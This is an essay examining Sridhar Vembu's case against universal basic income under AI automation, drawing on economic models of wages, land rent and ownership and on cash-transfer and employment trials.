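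Whether land gets more expensive depends on how people respond to cheap goods. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, models a competitive economy with an automated good, a good in fixed supply such as land, and an ordinary resource that people can either consume or turn into the automated good. Total rent on the land is (β/γ)(M − qX), where M is the total stock of the ordinary resource, qX is the part turned into the automated good, and β/γ measures how much people want land compared with the resource itself.

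Suppose M is 100 and β/γ is 1. If automated goods take up 60 of the resource, land rent is 40. If AI then makes these goods so cheap that they take up only 20, rent doubles to 80, because people have more left over to bid for land. But if people respond to the lower prices by buying so much more that the goods take up 70, rent falls from 40 to 30. Song's formula assumes preferences that keep spending on land in proportion to spending on the resource. The general point that people can use what they save on gadgets to compete for houses doesn't require such a specific assumption.

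Suppose the basket's price of 20 consists of 12 for machine-made goods and 8 for housing. If the price of the machine-made goods falls to 2 while rent doubles to 16, the basket costs 18. The household saves only a tenth, although machine-made goods have become five-sixths cheaper. Machine-made goods could therefore become nearly free, as Vembu expects, while the cost of living stays high.

### A shrinking labour share without a monopolist

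Vembu could also argue that everyone would still earn something if monopolists had not taken the income. Models of full automation are a good test of this claim, because an economist can build one without monopolies. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) analyses an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computers.

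In a simplified version of Restrepo's model, output is Y = A(K + bL) once machines do every task that growth depends on. K is the amount of computing power, L is the number of workers, b is the computing power needed to do one worker's job, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. In a competitive market, each worker earns what she adds to output, which is Ab, and each unit of computing power earns A. Wages (AbL) and payments for computing power (AK) add up to Y, so there is no monopoly rent.

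Labour's share is the part of income that goes to people for work, here bL/(K + bL). With 100 workers, and with A and b both equal to 1:

| Computing power (K) | Output | Wage per worker | Total wages | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

Labour's share falls from a half to a hundredth while every seller faces competition. An antitrust authority would find nothing to prosecute.

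The wage column supports Vembu, however. Each worker earns 1 throughout, because Ab doesn't depend on K. The owners of computers become vastly richer, but the worker can buy as much as before, and a shrinking share of income doesn't by itself stop her from feeding herself.

Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to the old ways of producing, they would make goods worth their pre-AGI wages, and the rest of the economy would lose output worth whatever they had been earning. A competitive economy already gets as much output as it can from its workers and machines, so the move can't raise total output. The workers must therefore have been earning at least their pre-AGI wages before they moved.

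This holds for workers as a group, but a programmer could still lose most of her income. If software improves at every task, b falls but A rises to match, and the wage stays the same. If software improves only at writing code, b falls for programmers and their pay falls with it. Anyone in the model who can work finds a job at the going wage, so the only people who earn nothing are those who can't work or who do unpaid work, such as looking after a parent.

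The world is a long way from the bottom row of the table. Restrepo puts the computing capacity of the whole economy at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The comparison is a poor guide to job losses, because software can often replace a worker with far less computing than a brain uses, but K would still have to grow enormously. Another indication comes from Phil Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026 that even in American computers and electronics, capital gets only about half of the income if one counts the whole supply chain.

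Labour may also keep more than 1%. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts by observing that tasks people find effortless, such as walking and handling objects, can take a machine enormous computing power. If growth depends on a physical task that takes too much computing to automate, people go on doing it and keep a share of the growing income. That would favour nurses and farmhands over programmers, as Vembu expects. Workers keep that share permanently only if no amount of computing could automate the task or the supply of computing stops growing, and Restrepo assumes neither.

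*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) is less encouraging about such work, because machines learn from the data that production generates. When the economy can't easily do without the tasks people perform, it does more of them, and machines eventually get better at those too. In that case, wages level off while output keeps growing.

### When machines compete with people for land and energy

Restrepo's guarantee on wages assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. He points out that the proof fails if production also needs another scarce input, because workers in the AI-free zone would have to compete with the AI economy for it.

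Korinek and Suh include such an input, which they label M for minerals or matter. When machines (K) and workers (L) are interchangeable, output is A(K + L)^α M^(1−α), and the wage is αA(K + L)^(α−1) M^(1−α). Because the exponent α − 1 is negative, every additional machine lowers the wage. Each new machine leaves less of M for each worker, just as a farmhand produces less when machines take over part of the field and leave him less land to work.

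In the formula, raising K from 100 to 9,900 with the same 100 workers multiplies K + L by 50. If the fixed resource accounts for a tenth of income, as in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, output and the resource owners' income both rise about 34-fold, while the wage falls by about a third. If the resource accounts for half of income, the wage falls by 86%. All these prices are competitive, so Vembu's anti-monopoly laws would not help a tenant who gets poorer as this economy grows.

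Technological progress counteracts this by raising A. A rise of 48% would cancel the loss of a third, and a sevenfold rise would cancel the loss of 86%. In another version of their model, Korinek and Suh let AI do research as well, and wages then grow explosively, though they expect fixed resources to slow this growth eventually. Restrepo also thinks the damage to wages would be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

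Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic about the long run, because technology can't improve forever. In a farming society, wages could not stay below the cost of food, since people would starve and the resulting shortage of workers would raise wages. Machines remove this floor because they need only energy and repairs. Comparative advantage doesn't restore it, because although a person and a machine can both gain from trading, the person's gain may be too small to live on. Barnett guesses that there is about a one-in-three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two-in-three chance within a century. The argument for the century estimate is stronger, because a shortage of railways and power lines can hold wages down only until somebody builds more.

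Restrepo also replies, in a footnote, that even with scarce land, wages and rents together would not fall, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That may be true of a nation, but in a village the rice-mill owner has land to rent out and the landless labourer has none, so their combined income can rise while the labourer's falls.

### Monopoly and concentrated ownership

A monopoly is a market with one seller, who can therefore set the price. Ownership is concentrated when a few people hold most of the assets, however many firms compete. If ten families owned a thousand robot farms that undercut each other, food would be cheap, but the families would still receive nearly all the income from producing it. Conversely, a town's only electricity company would have a monopoly, but if it belonged equally to all the residents, any excessive profit would go back to its customers.

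Competition law can deal with the electricity company's prices but not with the ten families' wealth. Share ownership is already far more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They also note that their results on inequality do not require perfect competition, only that workers and owners earn roughly what they contribute.

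Vembu is still right that monopoly is harmful, partly because it can lower pay. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) observe that the average wage equals labour's share multiplied by output per worker. Suppose output per worker is 100 and labour gets 60% of it, so the wage is 60. If automation cuts the share to 50% but raises output per worker to 140, the wage rises to 70. If a monopolist cuts the share to 50% by raising prices, with no gain in output, the wage falls to 50. Autor and Kausik estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019. Their data come from economies that still needed workers for nearly everything, so the estimate can't settle what would happen under full automation. It does show that people need to know why labour's share is falling before they decide whether to involve the competition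 authority.

Vembu himself mostly describes the danger in terms of ownership. In 2023 he asked who would own the "magical AI". He told an Outlook Business conclave that even if technology produced everything, the question would be "who derives the income? Who has access?" In the June 2025 post, as Open reported, he called automation "fundamentally an economic distribution problem". Rediff, summarising the October post, refers to monopolising the means of production, which could equally mean owning the machines or overcharging for what they make.

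His remedies are mostly about prices. If he means monopoly in the strict sense, premise 4 is false, because people without earnings need an income under competition too. If he means concentrated ownership, the premise is much closer to the truth, because an economy in which every household owned enough shares to live on the dividends would hardly need a basic income. But then anti-monopoly law is the wrong remedy, and premise 5 has to mean that states can spread ownership, which is harder than policing prices. Even on this reading the premise is a little too strong, because in a country where nine people in ten own plenty of shares, ownership isn't very concentrated, yet the tenth person could still need the payment.

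### The tools Vembu proposes

Antitrust is the most straightforward of his tools, and it can bring the basket down from 60 towards 20 if the seller has colluded or abused its position. A company that leads because it has the best model may have done neither. Growiec and colleagues explain that AI also tends towards few sellers because training a leading model is very expensive, while running extra copies is quick. Splitting one laboratory into five might mean paying for the training five times. India has considered rules for large digital firms that would apply before any harm is proven. The government set up a committee to look into this in February 2023, but it had not submitted its final report when Vembu spoke to Outlook Business.

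More competition could speed up job losses. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) treats the drop in dismissed workers' spending as a cost that firms impose on each other. If replacing a worker saves 4 a month but takes 8 of spending out of the industry's market, a monopolist would bear the whole loss and keep the worker. One of four equal competitors would lose only 2, so it would dismiss her. According to the paper, neither a basic income nor a tax on profits changes this incentive. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel that a general collapse in demand was unlikely, because it would require the people who gained the income to stop both spending and investing it. The effect may therefore be small, and it is no reason to protect monopolies, but competition that lowers the price of the basket may also increase the number of people who can't pay for it.

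Weaker copyright would make existing software, films and textbooks cheaper, since anyone could copy them. It would do less to lower the price of AI systems that customers use over the internet, because the company never hands over a copy. It would also hurt some of the people Vembu wants to help, such as village musicians, who could still charge for concerts but would lose the income from recordings.

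Openness rules can deal with that problem if they make the company release the model itself, so that others can run it and compete on price. The income then moves to whoever owns the computers. Growiec and colleagues expect computers and robots to be the slowest-growing essential input in a fully automated economy, and their owners' share of income to rise towards 100%. Free software wouldn't prevent that. Patel noted in June that renting an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips existed. According to Song, such rents fade if better software keeps getting more out of each machine, and persist if the machines set a hard limit on production. Building more capacity might therefore lower prices more than prosecuting its owners would.

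Vembu uses the payment system UPI as his model for AI. All participating banks and payment apps follow the same rules, so customers of one can pay customers of another, and no app can charge much for these payments. A public standard for AI could similarly let a clinic or a school switch suppliers without rebuilding its systems. But the comparison fails on cost, because processing a payment takes almost no computing and answering a question with an AI model takes far more. If a public AI service were as free as UPI, the state would have to pay for the chips and electricity or ration the answers.

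### When the AI is foreign

All these tools depend on the state having some power over the seller. In 2023 Vembu thought India had that power, and said that if AI providers threatened to leave, the country should call their bluff. That makes sense when the provider wants India's customers more than India needs the provider.

In June 2026 the United States imposed curbs on Anthropic's models, so the threat now came from a government rather than a company. An American firm willing to sell to India can't do so if its own government forbids it, and the Competition Commission of India can't fine the US government. According to Business Today's *Sridhar Vembu urges India to build sovereign AI after US Anthropic curbs* (2026), Vembu responded by urging India to build sovereign AI. He suggested that Indian organisations rely less on advanced foreign systems and more on smaller models, including open-source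 ones from India and China.

A smaller model can be useful even if it is worse, because it limits what the foreign seller can charge. Suppose a foreign firm sells the basket for 60 and an Indian firm with an open model can supply it for 40. The foreign firm then has to lower its price to about 40 or lose its customers. An Indian alternative at 90 would not force the price down, but it would still be worth having if the foreign supply stopped. Nobody can recall a model that Indian engineers have already downloaded, but they depend on Chinese developers to keep releasing new ones and on foreign manufacturers for most of the advanced chips to run them. Premise 5 is therefore only partly true for India. India can restrain sellers that want its market, and open models improve its bargaining position, but it can't order another country to supply the best AI. Business Today reported that in August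 Vembu offered hard-to-copy Indian technology as his alternative to basic income, which implies that he doesn't expect regulation to be enough.

Foreign ownership is a problem for basic income as well. If foreigners own 90% of the computing in the economy with 9,900 units, 8,910 of the 9,900 in capital income goes abroad, and residents are left with 990 plus their wages of 100. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality inside the country is the same whether foreigners take the gains or an autonomous AI keeps them. A government could still tax the sale of AI services to its residents, but much of the money would come from the people it meant to pay.

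### Giving people a share of the machines

If ownership is the real concern, the obvious remedy is to spread it more widely. Sam Altman of OpenAI has moved in this direction. Rajan (2026), in *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, quotes him as saying he "used to be really excited" about UBI and would now prefer "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates". He called this universal basic wealth, then said he would like it to be "extreme" rather than basic. He has also suggested a universal basic compute, which would give people a share of computing power, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”*. In Restrepo's model the income goes to computing power, which is a reason to prefer that version.

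Shared ownership of computing can give people the same income as a basic income. If the 100 workers owned the 9,900 units of computing equally, each would receive 99 on top of a wage of 1. If the government instead left ownership unchanged and taxed capital income at 10%, it could pay everyone 9.9, and more at higher rates. Both payments grow as computing grows, whereas a fixed payment would fall further and further behind. Growiec and colleagues therefore group the two policies as the most likely to reduce inequality lastingly, provided that the basic income rises with capital income.

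The two differ more in who ends up with the wealth. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) compares taxes in a simulated economy where income shifts from labour to capital. Annual wealth taxes lower the Gini coefficient for wealth from about 0.63 to about 0.15, while an income tax that pays for a UBI hardly changes it. The UBI can still help people who spend it on food, even though their wealth doesn't grow, but they still depend on next year's payment.

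That dependence worries Imas. At present people can sell their labour whatever the government thinks of them. If they live on a cheque, he told Patel, it matters a great deal who is in power, whereas someone who owns shares is simply a shareholder. This seems a better reason to call a UBI "dystopian" than any argument about prices, and it would apply even in a perfectly competitive economy. Shares offer only some protection, since a government can also tax dividends or seize property, though it would probably find that harder if rich and poor held the same shares.

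Someone also has to choose which shares to hand out. Patel asked what would happen if the state handed out stock in Anthropic but the profits went to a robotics company nobody had heard of. A broad fund reduces that risk, but it would miss companies that have not yet gone public. Rajan objects that the people who most need money would spend the wealth rather than keep it, and that the schemes on offer provide far too little to live on.

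A public fund avoids the first of these objections. Norway puts its oil profits into one, and Norwegians cannot sell a personal portion of it when they are short of money. Autor and Kausik mention Norway as a country that may still serve most of its citizens despite a low labour share. A country without its own leading AI company could use a fund to hold foreign shares, if it could find the money to buy them. India would then receive dividends from firms it cannot regulate, but the dividends would not restore its access to a model that Washington had withheld.

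## Whether income without a job leaves people without purpose

Dividends from a share in the machines would reach people who have no job, just as a UBI would. Spreading ownership therefore does not answer critics who call such a future dystopian because nobody would have to work. They fear people would become dependent and idle, and would feel useless however comfortably they lived. Vembu came close to this view in his February post on self-worth.

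The charge treats four things as one. Income is money to live on, and employment is a paid job. Activity is whatever fills a person's day, and purpose is the sense that it matters. People often have some of these without the others:

| Person | Income | Employment | Activity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired teacher who volunteers at a library | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Daughter who cares for her father unpaid | No | No | Yes | Usually |
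| Well-paid consultant who thinks nobody reads his reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heir who lives on rents | Yes | No | Up to him | Up to him |

The retired teacher alone refutes the claim that nobody can have a purpose without a job. The daughter lacks only money. The consultant has everything a job can offer and still feels that he wastes his days, but he may be unusual. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which 94% of workers in jobs that sociologists had considered useless or alienating found their work meaningful.

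The heir most resembles someone who grows up with a generous UBI. Lottery winners offer some evidence about heirs, since they also receive money they didn't earn. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports that large wins in Sweden left mental health unchanged and raised life satisfaction very slightly. Other lottery studies found better mental health, and one found signs of harm. Unearned money therefore doesn't reliably make people miserable, but lottery winners can keep jobs they like, unlike programmers who have lost theirs to AI.

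So the critics need the more modest claim that most people who lost their jobs, unlike the retired teacher, would be left without purpose.

### What a job gives people besides pay

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda gave the best-known explanation of why people might lack purpose without a job. In the early 1930s she and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian town that had lost its factory in the Depression. One woman there told them she missed more than the wages: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive".

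Jahoda later listed five things that a job provides besides pay. It structures the day and the week, brings people into contact with others outside the family, and gives them a share in an aim that no one could achieve alone. It also gives them status and identity, and makes them do something even when they would rather not.

A worker gets all five without looking for them. The retired teacher had to find the library, offer her time and keep turning up, and she had habits from her career to help her. A UBI replaces the wage but leaves each person to arrange the other five, which some people will do badly. This is a better argument for Vembu's side than the suggestion that people are lazy, because it applies to people who want to be busy.

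Marienthal can't prove it, however, because the townspeople lost their wages along with their work. Jahoda's list also applies to more than paid jobs. The priest in Vembu's empty temple has fixed hours, a recognised position and duties he can't put off, and he serves a tradition much older than himself. A choir or a festival committee can offer much the same. People seem to need an institution that expects something of them, which for most adults today is an employer.

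Joanna Bryson, who teaches the governance of AI at the Hertie School in Berlin, is more concerned with power. In testimony to British parliamentarians, which she published in 2018, she said that employment "is a form of security". A person who is paid for a skill and the person who pays her are both safer because each has somebody who depends on them. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (Bryson, 2025), she applied this to UBI. She argued that if a government cuts a group off from the economy and sends them money, "We make them expendable, at least in the eyes of tyrants." A ruler who can no longer afford the payments can stop them without losing anything he needs.

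Bryson also guessed that many technologists like the idea because they believe most people's endeavours are worthless, which makes giving them money seem humane. This is close to Vembu's complaint about the intellect-worshipping modern man. But it is a guess about motives, and a policy can be sound even if some of its supporters have a low opinion of other people.

Bryson's argument about security is harder to dismiss, but it covers two kinds of dependence. A frail man depends on his daughter's care whether or not anyone pays her for it, and a UBI wouldn't change that. A ruler depends on people who pay taxes, run the railways and serve in the army. AI could end the ruler's dependence by doing that work, and then having a job wouldn't protect people either. Bryson would rather raise the minimum wage than pay a basic income, but a higher minimum wage also gives employers more reason to replace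 workers with machines.

Vembu's alternative has the same weakness. If the profits of technology companies pay for forest rangers and musicians, a government that could safely stop a UBI could just as safely stop those wages. Pensioners are a more hopeful example. They produce little for sale, yet elected governments hesitate to cut their pensions because pensioners vote. Bryson's warning is therefore a strong reason to protect elections and write any payment into law, but a weaker reason to prefer wages once the people in power no longer need the work.

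A UBI can also free people from other kinds of dependence. The unpaid daughter may rely on a husband or brother for every rupee, and an employee may put up with a bad manager because she can't afford to leave. A UBI doesn't depend on the approval of a relative or manager, so a woman who receives it can refuse either of them.

### An experiment in a refugee camp

Hussam and colleagues came closest to testing whether work benefits people apart from the pay. They studied Rohingya refugees who had fled ethnic cleansing in Myanmar and lived in camps in Bangladesh, where they could not legally hold formal jobs. Only 11% had worked in the previous month, and 78% were depressed according to a standard questionnaire.

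The researchers chose 745 adults aged 18 to 45, about 30% of them women, and assigned them by lot, block by block, to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- 83 blocks got work, at 150 taka (about $1.77) a day for an average of three days a week
- 33 blocks got 450 taka a week, the same as the workers earned, for answering a five-minute weekly survey
- 33 blocks got 50 taka a week for the same survey

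The workers walked around their part of the camp four times a day and recorded on picture sheets what fifteen neighbours were doing. This took about two and a half hours a day. The researchers told them that aid organisations would use the information to improve services.

Work raised an index of mental and social wellbeing by 0.21 points compared with the group that got almost nothing. The same money without work raised it by 0.06, a difference that could have been due to chance. Workers were ten percentage points less likely to be depressed. They also reported fewer days of illness and did better on memory and arithmetic tests, although the job required neither reading nor arithmetic. Cash alone increased life satisfaction but had no clear effect on the other measures.

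At the end, the researchers offered the workers a surprise extra week of work and asked what pay they would accept. The paper's figures for the share willing to work for nothing range from 66% to 70%. About 55% of all the workers preferred the unpaid week to an easy survey that paid 200 taka, roughly what the average refugee had in savings. Nearly everyone who said they wanted the week did the work.

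This is strong evidence for Jahoda's general claim, but weaker evidence for her list. Giving some workers a calendar of their working days in advance made no difference to how they felt, though the job itself gave all of them some structure. Workers had hardly more conversations than people who received only cash. Their sense of standing in the community rose little once the researchers allowed for their standing in the family, where the change was clearest. Men who worked felt more valuable to their families, while men who received only cash felt, if anything, less valuable than before. Women felt more valuable in both cases, and cash without work also strengthened their belief that they had a right to make household decisions.

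The men probably reacted this way partly because of the idea that a man should be the breadwinner. If most men had no job, that idea might weaken, or many families might be unhappy for a generation.

The refugees were also in an unusual position because they couldn't legally take a job, move to a city or open a proper business, so the 450 taka gave them few new ways to spend their time. Hussam and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and warn against extending its findings to other places and kinds of work.

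The result is also hard to use against UBI because the experiment had no group that received the cash and did the same rounds as volunteers. It can't show whether people benefited from having a job or from having something useful to do. Most workers wanted the extra week even without the wage, which suggests that the activity mattered a great deal. If so, UBI combined with well-organised voluntary work might have done them nearly as much good.

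### What people did with unconditional cash

Three large trials gave people money to spend as they liked. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised September 2025) describes a US trial run by the research organisation OpenResearch. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on work in a German pilot, and a paper by Bohmann and colleagues, updated in March 2026, reports on wellbeing. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) covers the first two years of a trial in rural Kenya by the charity GiveDirectly.

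| | United States | Germany | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $1,000 a month | €1,200 a month | About $0.75 a day for each adult |
| Length | 3 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| Recipients | 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40 | 107 people living alone, aged 21 to 40 | Every adult in the chosen villages |
| Working hours | 1 to 2 fewer a week | About 1.3 fewer a week | No overall change |
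| Wellbeing | Higher in the first year only | Higher, and still higher 18 months after the last payment | Higher after about two years |

The American payments raised household income by about 40%. Recipients became 3.9 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work, and they earned about $1,800 a year less than people in the comparison group, not counting the payments. Their partners cut their working hours by about as much as recipients did. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that employment fell mainly among recipients under 30, with no clear effect on older recipients.

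People spent most of their extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. This counts against the expectation that a UBI would lead people to do much more caregiving and cultural work. But they gained only an hour and a half a week, about thirteen minutes a day, and few people could take on a large project or learn an instrument in that time.

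Recipients in the German experiment hardly changed how much they worked. The share with a job stayed the same, and about 3% moved to part-time work, a shift small enough to be due to chance. Some news reports, including CTV News' *A German experiment gave people a basic monthly income*, said that both groups worked 40 hours a week, but the researchers' paper reports the small drop shown in the table. "We find no evidence that people love doing nothing," Susann Fiedler, one of the researchers, told reporters.

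The German trial is especially useful here because its surveys asked people how meaningful they found their lives. Recipients' answers improved by a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the comparison group, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Roughly half of that gap arose because the comparison group's answers got worse. The result is also less certain than the others, because it is only weakly significant without a correction for recipients' slightly lower starting scores. The gains in mental health and life satisfaction were larger. Recipients also felt more autonomous, the opposite of what we would expect if the payments made them dependent, although their payments were guaranteed for three years and no politician could take them away.

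Recipients spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends and gave away 7% to 8% of the money. Their volunteering rose from just under an hour a week to about an hour and twenty minutes, but with only 107 recipients, the increase could easily be due to chance.

Bohmann and colleagues suggest several reasons why wellbeing lasted in Germany but faded in America. American recipients shared the money with an average of two other people at home, while German recipients had it to themselves. Germany also has nearly universal health insurance, so recipients there had to spend less of the money on emergencies. Citing Jahoda, they add that the Americans worked less and may have lost some of the benefits of a job.

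That last explanation can't account for much. If the money alone had raised average wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, the roughly four people in a hundred who left the labour force could have cancelled out that gain only if their own wellbeing had fallen by about five standard deviations each, far more than it would fall even after a bereavement. Slightly shorter hours for the others could hardly make up the difference. Sharing the money and having a weaker safety net seem more likely reasons.

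In Kenya the money led people to spend fewer hours working on other people's farms and slightly more in their own businesses. The number of businesses outside farming rose by a quarter, mostly in retail, and their net revenues nearly doubled. Depression fell substantially. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya*, recipients went hungry less often, and the twelve-year payments had the most lasting effects.

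Kenya's results are similar to those in other poorer countries. Knight (2026), in *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis of Unconditional cash*, reproduces the summary of an analysis of 115 studies of 72 cash programmes, which found that, on average, people worked more and their psychological wellbeing improved after they received money. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) describes a Ugandan programme in which men who had received a single grant earned 22% more than a comparison group twelve years later. The difference had largely disappeared nine years after the grant, but returned during the pandemic.

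A poor villager often has work she could do but lacks the money to start. Cash lets her buy a second goat or stock for a stall. So the fear that free money makes people idle has little support in the case of the rural Indians Vembu writes about. Richer recipients do work less, but so far only a little.

### What the trials can't show

All of these people, like the villagers in India's own pilot in Madhya Pradesh, lived in economies that still depended on human work. An American who cut her hours chose to do so and could change her mind, but someone whose occupation has disappeared did not choose to stop working. Feeling rejected may hurt that person more than having nothing to do.

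People in the trials also worked only one or two hours less a week, while the concern about AI is that they will lose all forty. People probably give up the hours they value least first, such as a late weekend shift, and the last ones they would give up may be those that get them out of the house. The effect of losing a whole job therefore can't be calculated by multiplying the effect of losing an hour and a half.

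The payments also added to people's existing income. In the United States, $12,000 a year came on top of an average household income of about $29,900. If the wages disappeared and only the $12,000 remained, the household would be much poorer, so its unhappiness would be weak evidence that people need jobs. A fair test would have to replace the lost wages in full, which for well-paid software workers would cost far more per person than any of these trials did.

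People also behave differently when they know the money will stop. The Germans saved more than a third of it, and leaving a career at 30 for three years of payments would have been rash. A lifelong UBI might therefore reduce work by more than the trials suggest. The Kenyan payments are a better guide on this point because they last twelve years, but villagers there could rely on the surrounding economy. Their new stalls had customers, and people from outside the village took over the farm jobs they left.

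How people cope without a job also depends on what others around them are doing. Bernhard and colleagues paid 107 people in a country of more than 80 million, and wrote that the effects of a large-scale scheme are "harder to predict". If a recipient in that trial had stopped working, her friends would still have been at work all day. If most of them were free too, she might have more company and feel less ashamed, and somebody might organise a weekday football league. Or the whole town might lose heart, as Marienthal did. The money in the trials also came mostly from donors, so nobody had to pay the taxes that a national scheme would require. An outside evaluator of the Kenyan paper, whose comments appear under *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study*, raised a similar concern about using it to judge a UBI across a whole economy.

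These gaps don't all favour one side. A permanent payment might make people work less than the trials suggest, while a society with fewer jobs might develop better things for people to do. The trials count against the stronger claim that a regular payment by itself takes away people's purpose, because the German recipients, if anything, came to find their lives more meaningful. The trials don't show what happens to people who receive the payment and can't find a job.

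### Freedom to do what Vembu praises

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, probably the best-known academic defender of basic income, would say that Vembu has it backwards. In his view, people are really free to do something only if they have the means as well as the legal right. A call-centre worker in Chennai may legally spend her days practising the veena, but she isn't free to do so in any useful sense if she would go hungry by the end of the month. A UBI would give her that freedom, and it would also let the daughter care for her father without begging from her brother and the priest keep his temple open without a congregation.

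The American broadcaster KVIA says a UBI is meant to give people the freedom to change jobs, retrain, care for others or do creative work. Ireland already pays artists on roughly this principle.

Van Parijs also answers the complaint that some people would do nothing useful. He argues that when there are fewer good jobs than people who want them, a job is a scarce and valuable possession, and those who hold one owe something to those who go without. Someone who surfs all day instead of working leaves a job for someone who wants it. The argument gets stronger if AI makes jobs scarcer.

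Vembu's own words support much of this. In February he wrote of the carers, priests and others on his list that "none of them do it because those activities pay well", as quoted in Republic World's *AI May Pose A Serious Challenge To Our Self-Worth*. If he is right, these people need income for food and rent rather than for motivation, and a UBI would cover those expenses. He also treats it as a mistake to measure one's worth by the economic value one adds, so it is harder for him than for Bryson to argue consistently that people will feel worthless unless an employer pays them.

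Vembu has a partial answer, though he hasn't addressed it to Van Parijs. The people he admires already have a calling. Someone who has spent fifteen years testing software may have none, and she won't learn an instrument or meet anyone who needs her just because she receives a monthly payment. The American recipients mostly rested, which is mild evidence for this. The cultural bedrock he described in August suggests he thinks such people lack temples, festivals and families that give them duties and train them to carry them out. A defender of UBI can accept all of that and reply that these institutions need people with time, which a UBI provides. That would bring both sides to the combination of payments and activities that Vembu allowed for in February.

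Vembu could give a better answer by starting with the people who receive care. The freedom Van Parijs defends lets each person choose what to do, but an old man with dementia needs someone at three in the morning, every night. Plenty of people will volunteer to read to him on a Sunday afternoon, but it usually takes a wage to fill the other shifts. A UBI would probably push that wage up, because nobody would have to take the job to eat. Defenders of UBI count this as an advantage, since night carers earn too little now. But the old man would still need someone able to pay for a carer, even in a country where everyone has a basic income.

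## Which work people will still want humans to do

An old man who needs a carer at three in the morning wants something another person can do for him. Much of what Vembu lists can be done without anyone else wanting it. "Humans have infinitely many things to do" is true even of a man who sings devotional songs alone in his kitchen. If his neighbours ask him to sing at the temple festival, he is doing work that someone else wants, but it is a job only if the festival committee and others like it pay him enough to live on.

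Vembu's sentence shows only that people won't run out of activities worth doing. AI hardly threatens those activities, because people can still sing even if a computer writes better songs. Work done for others, however, is limited by how much of it they can use.

If each of a village's 1,000 people listens to five hours of live music a week, in audiences of 50, the village needs 100 hours of concerts. That is enough work for ten solo singers who each perform ten hours a week. Care takes far more labour, because a carer often looks after one person at a time. Someone who needs company day and night needs 168 hours of it a week, which is more than four full-time jobs.

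So premise 2 is true if it means that people will always have something worthwhile to do. But for Vembu's argument to show that they can earn a living from it, other people must want a great deal of that activity and want humans to do it.

### Why people might prefer a person

Human-preferred work is work that customers or society want a person to do even when a machine could do it just as well. Vembu relied on this idea in his April remark about robot carers and priests.

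Trust is one reason people prefer a human for some work. Parents can question a childminder, ask her previous employers about her and hold her responsible if she is careless. This reason weakens as machines build up a good record. A moral objection is more durable, since someone who thinks it wrong to leave a dying woman with a robot will think so even if the robot makes no mistakes.

Sometimes customers specifically want a person. People still pay to watch sprinters, even though motorbikes have been faster for over a century. Bryson adds that people like to pay others partly because it "makes us feel good".

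Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard measured these attitudes in *Performance or Principle*, a working paper of October 2025. They surveyed 2,357 American adults, who together rated 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, each person rated a sample of the jobs twice, first for today's AI and then for a hypothetical AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the feeling that using AI in a job is wrong whatever the benefits.

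People supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the better, cheaper kind. That leaves 42%, including bakers and the operators of nuclear reactors, as Harvard's own article on the study reports (SUFE's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) reprints it). Only about 12% of occupations were off limits on moral grounds. A blog post, *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), lists some of the scores:

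| Occupation | Repugnance (1 to 7) | Vembu's heading |
|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | Scripture |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Nurture |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Nurture |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 | None |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Culture |
| Biostatisticians | 2.54 | None |
| File clerks | 2.17 | None |

The survey is good evidence for Vembu. He drew up his list without it, and three of his four headings, all except nature, appear among the five highest-scoring occupations. An average of about 25 people rated each occupation, so the order within the top five means little, but the gap between clergy and file clerks is far too wide to be due to chance.

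The 12% is a share of occupations, though, not of jobs, so funeral directors count for as much as childcare workers, who are far more numerous. The respondents were all American and were giving opinions about a hypothetical machine. Riley warns that people may feel differently "when it actually starts happening". He expects them to become less comfortable with automation, but they could also get used to it.

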